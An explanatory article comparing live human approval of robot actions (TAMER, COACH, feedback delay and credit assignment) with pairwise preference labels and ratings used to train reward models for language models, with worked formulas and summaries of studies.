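# Live approval of robot actions compared with pairwise preference labels for language models

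## What is being compared

Learning from human feedback trains robots and software using people's judgements instead of a hand-written measure of success. It suits tasks where success is easier to recognise than to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but a person can look into the pan and see whether the egg is scrambled.

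Live approval is a signal of approval or disapproval, either a number or a plain good/bad, that a person called the trainer gives while a robot is acting. A pairwise label records which of two finished outputs a person called the annotator preferred. Researchers have mostly used live approval with robots and simulated agents, while pairwise labels are best known from language models.

### A cup on a shelf

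A robot arm stands at a table with a cup in front of it and a shelf above. The trainer sits where she can see the arm, the cup and the shelf, and has two keys, + and −. She knows the cup should end up standing on the shelf, but the robot's software doesn't contain this goal.

The software reads the camera and the joints several times a second, each time picking a small movement and carrying it out. The arm grips the cup and lifts it towards the shelf, and the trainer presses +. Then the wrist rolls, the cup tips, and she presses −. Her press comes perhaps half a second after the wrist began to roll, a lag called the feedback delay. By then the arm has made several more movements, so the software has to work out which movement the − was for. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The software then lowers its estimate of how much the trainer likes that movement in that position. The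 next time the arm is in a similar position, possibly within the same attempt, the software is more likely to pick a different movement.

Training continues until the trainer is satisfied or gives up. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which the learner keeps a model of the trainer's signals and can still use it to choose actions after the trainer leaves.

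### Two answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a language model why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The model's word choice is partly random, so the developers can generate two different answers. Answer A explains that cold makes starch recrystallise faster. Answer B attributes the staling to dry air and adds three paragraphs about bread bins. An annotator, perhaps days later, reads both side by side, takes as long as the job allows, and chooses A.

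The database stores the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, but usually not the reason for it. Once the developers have thousands of such records, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model, without annotators watching, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

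In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked in this order to make InstructGPT, after first training the model to imitate answers written by the labellers. To save time, they asked each labeller to rank four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking gives a label for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six labels and nine yield 36. Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting new labels on the improved model's answers.

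### The shared vocabulary

Both procedures borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn behaviour from reward by trial and error.

The state is the situation in which the learner has to choose. For the arm, it includes the joint angles and the position of the cup; for the language model, it is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is what the learner does next, such as moving the wrist slightly or writing the next word. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each state. It may be probabilistic, so the same state can lead to different actions. A roll-out is one complete attempt at a task, such as everything the arm does from its first movement until the cup is on the shelf or has fallen to the floor.

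Reward is a number for how good an action was in a given state. In a textbook problem the environment supplies it, as a video game supplies points. The learner normally tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole attempt, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later reward counts:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. It counts for nothing if γ = 0 and in full if γ = 1. The choice of γ matters for the robot arm, because a firm grip now may earn a reward only when the cup reaches the shelf. It hardly matters in the set-up that Ouyang and colleagues used, where the model answers a question, the reward model scores the answer and the episode ends, so the whole answer can be seen as a single action.

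Knox and Stone argue that a trainer's key-press differs from a reward, although it looks like one. A trainer who presses − as the robot's wrist rolls has already foreseen the spill, so she is judging the movement's consequences as well as the movement.

The reward model is a model trained to predict how people would judge an action or output. It is needed because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, some learners require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score by hand. A TAMER-style learner also has a reward model in this sense, since it predicts the trainer's signals, but it learns from ratings rather than comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as one piece of behaviour with a number attached, and a comparison as two pieces of behaviour with an order between them. Fitting a model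 to ratings is ordinary regression, in which the software reduces the squared difference between the number it predicts and the number the person gave. A comparison contains no such number, so the software needs a rule that relates the order to scores.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the prevalent approach. Call the score of answer A r_A and the score of answer B r_B. Then

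P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the starch answer 1.2 and the dry-air answer 0.2. The difference is 1, for which the formula gives an expected probability of 0.73 that an annotator chooses the starch answer. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

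In training, the software uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices, adjusting the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the annotator picked. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31, while a vote for B gives a loss of 1.31 and moves the scores further because the model had rated it less likely.

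The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73. Pairwise labels therefore don't set a zero point, and the scores from a reward model trained only on these labels don't show whether two answers are both good or both bad. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own written answers average zero. The trainer's + and − keys, by contrast, have a zero between them from the start.

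The same formula works for robots. For a clip of a moving robot, r_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in the clip. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. The software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and drops pairs that can't be compared. The unmodified formula implies that at a score difference of 10 a person would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries. People make mistakes more often than that, so they assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice from rising above 0.95.

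The formula also assumes that each output has the same score for every annotator. If half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the fit treats their disagreement as noise.

### Two separate histories

Live approval comes from animal training. In clicker training, the trainer first teaches the animal to associate a clicking sound with a reward, then uses the click alone to mark good behaviour. Knox and Stone recount how researchers applied the idea to a robot dog and a simulated one in 2002. Other early work treated human approval as an additional reward for a standard learner. Isbell and colleagues put a software agent called Cobot into LambdaMOO, a text-based online social world, where it adapted to approval from several users. Thomaz and Breazeal did something similar with an agent in a virtual kitchen in 2006. TAMER, in 2009, modelled the trainer's signal separately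 from any environmental reward. It was first tested on Tetris and on a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. COACH, published by MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, treats the trainer's signal as a measure of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average.

Learning from comparisons is more recent than learning from live approval. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with large neural networks, asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long of simulated robots and Atari games. They knew about the live methods but didn't use them, because learning only while a trainer gives feedback seemed infeasible for a game that takes thousands of hours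 of experience. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 applied the method to text, for continuing a passage in a given style and for writing summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions, and ChatGPT followed later that year. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also traces the method's origins further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

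The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) causes some confusion. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that pairwise preferences are now so common that many people use RLHF to mean only them. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term for many kinds of feedback, but limit their survey to methods in which the learner does not wait for the person and the person need not always be present. Much of live approval falls outside that limit, so people reading about RLHF will find much more about annotators than about trainers.

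### Four differences in one contrast

A trainer pressing keys to judge a robot's actions and an annotator choosing between two language model outputs give feedback that differs in four ways: when the judgement is made (during or after the behaviour), what it covers (one action or a whole output), whether it is absolute or relative, and whether the behaviour is physical or textual. If a study found that one method worked better, that result alone would not show which of the four differences was responsible.

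A trainer who presses the − key to disapprove of a robot arm's movement can still change the rest of that movement, but can't undo what the arm has already done. Because the press comes after the action it judges, it can be unclear which action the trainer meant. A label on a finished answer or a recording comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it is clear what the label refers to.

Judgements also differ in how much behaviour they cover, which Kaufmann and colleagues call granularity. Judging a long stretch gives the person more context but leaves more of the credit assignment to the software. Judgements of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to provide. They need not be live, since an annotator can mark each line of reasoning in a finished solution to a mathematics problem right or wrong.

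An absolute judgement concerns one thing and a relative judgement concerns two or more. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) isolates this difference by following the 2017 clip comparisons closely but showing people one short video at a time and asking whether it is good or bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lets people choose how many classes to sort the clips into, with a minimum of two. For a simulated one-legged robot, an immediate fall belongs in the lowest class and several hops in a row in the highest. The distinction between absolute and relative can blur, since a trainer who has watched twenty attempts will probably compare the next one with them. To handle this, Metz and colleagues count a judgement as relative only if it explicitly contrasts examples in an immediate shared context.

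The medium matters partly because it affects whether a developer can repeat a situation exactly. A language model can answer the same question twice from the same state, but with a real robot arm the cup is never in quite the same place. Even the simulated clips of 2017 generally began from different states, which makes a comparison harder to interpret. The distinction between physical and textual also leaves out simulation, where both TAMER and the clip comparisons began. Simulated robots provide little evidence about breakage or wear. More recent work such as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies comparisons between stretches of behaviour to real robots.

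Many schemes in use or under study mix the four properties differently.

| Scheme | Timing | Unit | Judgement | Medium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + or − while an arm moves | During | Recent action | Absolute | Physical | The cup on the shelf |
| + or − during a game of Tetris | During | Recent action | Absolute | Simulated | Knox and Stone |
| Approval of an agent in a text world | During | Recent action | Absolute | Textual | Cobot |
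| Choice between two answers | After | Whole output | Relative | Textual | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Thumbs-up on a finished answer | After | Whole output | Absolute | Textual | Chatbot feedback buttons |
| Step labels on finished reasoning | After | One step | Absolute | Textual | Marking a proof line by line |
| Comparison of robot video clips | After | Short segment | Relative | Simulated | Christiano and colleagues |
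| "Good" or "bad" for one clip | After | Short segment | Absolute | Simulated | *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* |
| Star rating of a robot's attempt | After | Whole roll-out | Absolute | Physical | One to five stars for a cleaned room |

Rows that differ in only one column are the useful ones to compare when looking for causes. In principle, the thumbs-up and the choice between two answers differ only in whether the judgement is absolute or relative. In practice, they also differ in a fifth way, which is who decides when to give feedback. Annotators answer when asked, while users press the thumb only when they choose to. Metz and colleagues, who list nine dimensions of feedback, suggest that a volunteered thumb probably marks an answer the user found either very good or very bad. The robot's trainer also chooses when to give feedback, so live approval has the same complication.

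A cleaner design collects both kinds of judgement from the same person about the same events, as *RoboArena* (2025) does in evaluating robot policies in the real world. Its evaluators run two policies on the same task, estimate how far each roll-out got towards success, and then record which policy they preferred. Timing, unit and medium stay fixed, so only the form of the question varies.

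## Asking for "good or bad" or for "better or worse"

Suppose the robot arm tries twice to put the cup on the shelf and drops it both times. A trainer who judges each attempt separately can reject both by pressing − twice. An annotator who compares recordings of the two attempts has to pick one, perhaps because the cup got closer to the shelf, and the label doesn't show that both attempts failed.

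Letting people declare a tie doesn't show whether both attempts succeeded or both failed. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses an AI model to compare pairs of robot videos, and lets it declare a tie only when both videos show the same level of task completion. A tie could therefore mean that both videos show a dropped cup or that both show a cup on the shelf.

### What a comparison leaves out

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so annotators' choices can't show whether the starch answer and the dry-air answer score 1.2 and 0.2 or −3.8 and −4.8.

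Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, show what an absolute judgement adds. They treat a rating as a comparison between the output and a threshold, θ, which the software estimates from the data. For a plain good/bad judgement, with suitably chosen units, this gives

P(A judged good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − θ)))

With θ = 0, the starch answer has a 77% chance of a "good" if it scores 1.2, and the dry-air answer has a 55% chance if it scores 0.2. If they score −3.8 and −4.8 instead, their chances fall to 2% and under 1%. The threshold is a pass mark, and the difficulty with absolute judgements is that this mark exists only in the judge's mind.

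The missing zero doesn't affect training if the language model has to answer every question. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one question doesn't change which model is best. The zero does matter if the model could decline to answer, or if someone has to decide whether the model is good enough to release.

For a robot, the constant can also matter during training. An attempt's score is the sum of its steps' scores, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a typical step should score +0.1 or −0.1. If attempts can vary in length, a robot trained with +0.1 can raise its score by dragging out an attempt, while −0.1 rewards ending it early, even by dropping the cup.

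Comparisons also leave out how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that differ on three questions. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, while the other is slightly better on the other two. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such choices can always find the preferred model. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because nearly everyone will prefer the answer without the error, whether the error is a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice.

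As a remedy, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. The labellers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In one experiment, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. The amounts are still relative judgements, so they show how much better one answer is than the other but not whether the better one is good.

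The absolute quality of answers can affect training even when it uses only comparisons. *AIR* (2025) sorted pairs of answers by the score of the better answer while controlling the score gap within each pair. Models trained on pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 scored 9.35 points higher overall on benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. A developer who has stored only which answer was preferred can't sort the pairs this way.

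### A pass mark that moves

If a person's pass mark never changed, software could estimate it once and correct for it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether it changes. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a long detour round them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

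After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and +50. The labels along it included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright detour. So on the first step of the third walk, all the participants judged the same action in the same place, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

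| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the detour if the dog had been trampling the green squares and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from each of the others. The alright and good groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the lower mean for the alright group may be due to chance.

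This is a problem for any learner that assumes a fixed scale. TAMER, for example, fits one number to each action in each state. Given equal amounts of feedback averaging +9.8 and −18.3 for the same step, a least-squares fit gives about −4, a mild disapproval that matches neither group. A single trainer can create the same conflict if she starts to punish a step she used to reward as the dog improves. The software will then treat her new signals as evidence that the step was never good. COACH avoids this by treating each signal as relative to the learner's current behaviour.

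The remaining explanation for the result is that participants were asked for absolute judgments of single actions. Feedback delay can't explain it, since they judged every step as it came, and neither can a physical body, since the dog was simulated. Ratings of finished texts could therefore shift in a similar way, although this experiment didn't test them. The experiment probably made the shift easier to see, because the researchers told people in advance how good their dog was. The judgments of a trainer who knows less about the robot's past might shift less.

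People also set different thresholds for "good." In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated clips of simulated robots on scales they chose themselves, using 4 to 12 classes. They could extend the scale as they went, so someone who had already given a clip the lowest rating could give a worse one −1. They often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards in the simulator.

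*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies how such differences affect, in theory, the number of raters needed to rank items. It assumes that raters agree on each item's quality but that each has an unknown pass mark. A rater who approves of two items reveals nothing about their order, so ranking the items requires enough raters for someone's pass mark to fall between each pair. A scale with k levels has k − 1 pass marks, which divides the minimum number of raters by k − 1. Five stars could therefore need as few as a quarter of the raters that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down needs. Real raters also make mistakes and disagree about quality, which would probably make ranking harder.

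### Stars and choices on a real robot

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) compared the two forms of feedback on a physical robot. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. An experimenter first guided Pepper's arm through a movement that missed. Participants then tried to improve the movement over up to 80 attempts by the robot, stopping early if Pepper caught the ball five times in a row.

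Hindemith and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group rated each roll-out from one to five stars, and the other watched two roll-outs and chose the better one. The arm had five joints, and 50 numbers described its movement. In the star group, the software tried ten random variations of the current movement and then averaged them, giving more weight to those with more stars. In the choice group, it tried one random change and its exact opposite and adopted whichever the participant preferred, so it updated the movement after every two roll-outs instead of every ten. The size of the random changes was set to shrink at the same rate per roll-out in both groups.

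On average, Pepper first caught the ball on roll-out 18.9 with choices and roll-out 36 with stars. It caught the ball in 30% of all roll-outs with choices and 18% with stars. Both differences were statistically significant. Three people in the choice group and eight in the star group never got five catches in a row. Total teaching time didn't differ significantly, at about seven minutes for choices and six and a half for stars. In the questionnaires, the two groups gave similar answers about the robot's success, the system's usability and how hard they had to work.

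The advantage might have come from the software rather than the people, so Hindemith and colleagues ran each algorithm another 30 times with cameras in place of participants. The cameras measured how far the ball was from the cup as it fell past the rim. One algorithm received these distances in place of stars, and the other received the movement with the shorter distance as the preferred one.

| Source of judgement | Form | First catch (roll-out) | Share of catches |
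|---|---|---|---|
| People | Choice | 18.9 | 0.30 |
| People | Stars | 36.0 | 0.18 |
| Cameras | Choice | 27.9 | 0.19 |
| Cameras | Distance | 24.1 | 0.25 |

With cameras in place of human judges, the algorithm that had used stars caught the ball more often, and the difference in first catches was no longer significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were better at choosing than at giving stars. This is plausible, but the cameras also gave the rating algorithm more information than any participant could have, because a measured distance is much finer than a five-star scale. The weakness could therefore lie in the coarse scale as well as in how people used it.

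The interviews suggest that people did use the scale inconsistently. Many in the star group said they first gave high ratings when the ball came near the rim, then reserved them for catches once Pepper had made its first. Ratings shifted the same way in the dog experiment, but here people rated whole attempts by a real robot. The paper gives conflicting counts of how many people changed. In the text, Hindemith and colleagues count ten people who changed strategy and only one who kept the same ratings throughout. In their table, six changed and nine did not. They report a chi-squared statistic of 15.52 for the difference between the groups, but the counts in the table give about 7.1. In both the text and the table, nobody in the choice group reported a change.

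If Pepper misses all ten times in a batch and the participant gives every miss one star, all ten variations get the same weight, and the software learns nothing about which way to move. Choosing the better of two misses would still give it a direction. Being able to reject everything is therefore a disadvantage early in training, when nearly every attempt is bad.

This study compared absolute and relative judgements of finished physical movements, in one game with 30 people. It doesn't show that comparisons beat live approval, because both groups judged each whole attempt after it had ended. The two learning algorithms also differed, and the camera runs only partly separate the algorithms' effects from the people's.

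### Ratings against comparisons since 2025

A more recent study, by Metz and colleagues in 2025, found no general advantage for comparisons. They trained reward models on six types of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, in ten simulated environments for robots and driving. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across these environments. The best type overall was usually a score for a group of similar situations and actions, which would be hard to collect from people. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both lost much of their accuracy.

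All of this feedback came from software with access to the true reward. It produced each rating by reporting which of ten equal bands the reward fell into, so the scale never changed. The errors were random, unlike the systematic shift in the dog experiment. The simulation therefore removed the main weakness of absolute judgements. It also made comparisons easier by leaving out pairs with nearly equal rewards. The results show that ratings can train a robot as well as comparisons if people use a scale consistently, but the simulation did not test whether people would do so.

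*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes R4, a method that depends less on the rating scale. R4 takes one clip from each of a person's rating classes, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranking matches the order of the classes. It doesn't require a set distance between "bad" and "neutral". An earlier method, from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, sets numerical boundaries between the classes and pulls the predictions for each class towards that class's midpoint.

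With ratings from the eight participants, R4 did clearly better than the earlier method, which also learns from ratings. Robots trained with R4 ended with an average score of −28 against −45 on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, and 1,410 against 724 on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. R4 was also tested against three methods that learn from comparisons, and its final score was higher than those of all the other methods in four of six simulated tasks, but software supplied the ratings and comparisons in those tests. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three didn't take the workload survey. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so the score can't show whether rating is easier than comparing.

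R4 also shows that how people are asked for feedback and how the reward model is trained on it are separate choices. People gave absolute ratings, but the model was trained to match their ranking. Adding a constant to every predicted score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the model's scores have no meaningful zero. A developer who wants to know whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable has to go back to the original ratings.

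### Thumbs on finished texts

The opposite conversion, from comparisons to absolute labels, was the basis of an influential method for language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to train on answers that someone had marked good or bad, without needing two answers to the same question. They named the method Kahneman–Tversky Optimization after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It has no separate reward model. The score of an answer y to a question x comes from the language model itself:

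r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model would. A positive score means that training has made the answer more likely. The software then tries to increase one of two quantities, depending on the label:

good answer: λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

bad answer: λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the original overall. The software estimates it by pairing questions with answers to other questions. Making every answer more likely would raise z₀ along with r, so the model would gain nothing. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad labels. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest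 a weight of 10 to 15 for good answers and 1 for bad ones.

The researchers compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise labels and, like KTO, uses no separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO had used both answers in each pair as training examples, so the researchers also tried keeping only one answer per question. The KTO score fell to 50.0%, still 10 points above DPO.

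When the one-answer test was repeated on a dataset of conversations, keeping only one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, and the DPO model's 60% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so KTO's lead could be chance, but the test shows that training can work without pairs.

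Ethayarajh and colleagues created their labels from existing comparisons by marking the preferred answer good and the other bad, an assumption they call naive. A bad answer that beat a worse one was therefore labelled good. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether an answer was good enough, so each rater's private standard for "good enough" didn't affect the labels. For this reason, the experiments don't show that a thumbs-up is as reliable as a choice between two answers.

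Developers still use KTO. *SLIME* (2026) describes it as matching or exceeding pairwise methods such as DPO, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write software. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) recommends KTO when bad answers are noisy, scarce or not fully paired with good ones. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often fit this description because users seldom rate two answers to the same question.

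### Choosing the form

The choice between absolute judgements and comparisons should start from what has to happen if every output is bad. If the robot must stop, the model must withhold its answer, or an auditor must decide whether the system is fit to use, people need to give absolute judgements. If the system will act anyway and the aim is to find the best of several similar outputs, comparisons work better. A trainer giving live approval sees only one movement at a time, so her judgements will usually be absolute.

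Anyone who collects absolute judgements should expect the standard for "good" to shift. It makes sense to record who gave each judgement and when, and to avoid pooling raw numbers from different people. Showing everyone the same barely acceptable attempt at the start of each session might also help, though none of these studies tried it.

Asking for both ratings and comparisons is often best. Fageot and colleagues simulated the scoring of 100 items on a fixed budget, where a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. They first used ratings to find promising items, then concentrated the comparisons on those. With the largest budget in one version, either form alone gave a correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, and a mixture gave more than 0.9. Accuracy hardly changed as long as each form got at least a tenth of the budget. The simulation gave extra weight to scoring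 the best items correctly. Mixing the two forms brought no benefit when all items counted equally, a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget, and the software picked pairs at random.

For the cup-and-shelf task, an annotator could watch two recorded attempts, choose the better one, and then mark each as a success or a failure. While the arm still drops the cup every time, the software can learn from the choices which way to improve. The success marks show when the arm has learned the task.

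## Matching a live signal to the action it judged

A trainer's key-press records only a time, so the software has to infer which action the trainer was judging. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to see an action, judge it and press a key. This delay matters if the learner takes other actions in the meantime. In their Tetris experiments, Knox and Stone counted the final placement of a piece as one action, so the learner took less than one action per second. Trainers could judge each placement before the next one, and the software could attach every signal to the latest action. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car drives in a valley, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the car might have taken another five actions by the time a trainer responded. From experience, Knox and Stone consider several seconds between actions long enough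 for a trainer to label each one, and several actions per second too fast. They didn't look for the exact threshold.

The problem comes from judging live while the learner acts quickly. It doesn't require a physical body, since both tasks were simulated. A chatbot user who pressed a key while an answer was still appearing would create the same uncertainty about which words the press referred to. A developer can reduce the uncertainty in a simulation by slowing it down, at the risk of changing the task, but can't slow down a real cup that is tipping over.

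### Credit as an area under a curve

TAMER treats the delay as random. The developer chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely a delay of x seconds is. If a step began a seconds before the press and ended b seconds before it, the step's credit is the area under the curve between those times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = b to x = a

This is the probability that the trainer meant that step. The credits add up to 1 because the method assumes each press is about a single action. Knox and Stone accept that this assumption is sometimes wrong, but expect little harm from it because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. They always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that people can't respond faster than that.

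The Mountain Car experiment assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from action to button press was equally likely. Suppose a press comes just as a 0.15-second step ends. That step gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds before the press. The previous step ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press, and 0.10 seconds of it lie inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 0.10/0.4 = 0.25 of the credit. The two steps before that lie wholly inside the window and get 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 each. Earlier steps get none.

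The software then updates its model of the trainer. It describes each step by a list of numbers called features, such as the car's position and speed, and predicts the trainer's signal by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. When a press arrives, it combines the recent steps into one credit-weighted list, F:

F = Σ (credit of step × features of step)

error = h − w·F

new w = w + α × error × F

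Here h is the trainer's signal, w is the list of weights, and α is a small step size. Suppose each of the four steps has its own feature, all the weights start at zero, and α is 0.1. If the trainer presses −, which counts as −1, the error is −1 because the model predicted 0. From the most recent step to the oldest, the four weights change by 0, −0.025, −0.0375 and −0.0375. If the trainer presses nothing, the software leaves the weights unchanged, because she may have looked away or be satisfied with what the robot has learned.

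Later versions use the same credits differently. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which replaces the linear model with a neural network, labels every step in the window −1 and weights each example in training by its credit. A third version, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls delay-weighted aggregate reward, multiplies the signal by the credit, so the four steps get the labels 0, −0.25, −0.375 and −0.375. If the trainer presses again a moment later, the second press adds its own shares to these labels.

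### The same press with a wrong window

Suppose the robot arm also moves every 150 milliseconds. Its wrist rolls for two steps, then the arm levels the cup over the next two. The trainer means her − for the roll, but it arrives as the levelling ends. The table shows which steps get the credit under four assumptions about her delay.

| Movement | Time before press | No delay | 0.2–0.6 s | 0.2–0.8 s | 0.2–4 s |
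|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling, second step | 0–150 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levelling, first step | 150–300 ms | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Roll, second step | 300–450 ms | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Roll, first step | 450–600 ms | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Everything earlier | Over 600 ms | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

If the software assumes no delay, it assigns the whole − to the levelling, and the robot learns to avoid the movement that saved the cup. With the widest window, which *Deep TAMER* used, it assigns only 8% of the − to the roll and 89% to the earlier gripping and lifting. This error is less serious if the trainer also rewards gripping and lifting, because her other signals will gradually outweigh the misplaced ones. But the robot will need many more presses to learn that the roll was the problem.

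Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of delay in *DQN-TAMER*, using programs that imitated human trainers. An agent had to find its way through a maze on an 8 × 8 grid, and the simulated trainer gave +1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. When the signals came without delay, a learner that simply added them to the maze's own reward learned better than one that used the maze's reward alone. When they came zero, one or two moves late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the two learners performed about the same. Arakawa and colleagues also report that treating late signals as immediate can do a learner more harm than good.

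Their method worked well even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two moves were equally likely. A rough guess about the delay may therefore be good enough, as long as the window includes the right action. However, the method also learned from the maze's reward, which would have helped it recover from misplaced signals. A robot that learns only from a trainer would not have that help.

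*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the choice of curve shape as largely unexplored and notes that researchers often settle for a uniform window based on average human reaction times.

### Fixed shifts and fading traces

Real-time COACH, the version of COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on a robot, assumes that every signal is late by the same number of steps, d, instead of using a probability curve. It keeps a fading record of past actions, called an eligibility trace, so that a signal has less influence on older actions. At each step, the software multiplies the trace by a number λ slightly below 1 and adds the direction of policy change that would make the action taken d steps ago more likely. When a signal arrives, the software moves the policy along the trace if the signal is positive and against it if the signal is negative.

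The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, chose an action every 33 milliseconds. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, and used λ = 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1. With these settings, the influence of a press halves for about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. About 60% of it falls on actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press, and nearly all the rest on older ones. The action 0.2 seconds before the press always gets the most weight, so the settings suit only a very fast trainer. If a trainer takes 0.66 seconds to respond, the action she meant to judge gets about half as much weight as one the robot took almost half a second later.

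The trainer could also give +4, for which λ was 0.9999, so the trace took nearly four minutes to halve. Since training a behaviour took less than two minutes, a +4 strengthened almost everything the robot had done in the session. This lets a trainer reward a whole sequence, such as turning towards an object, driving up to it and stopping, but she has to be sure she liked all of it.

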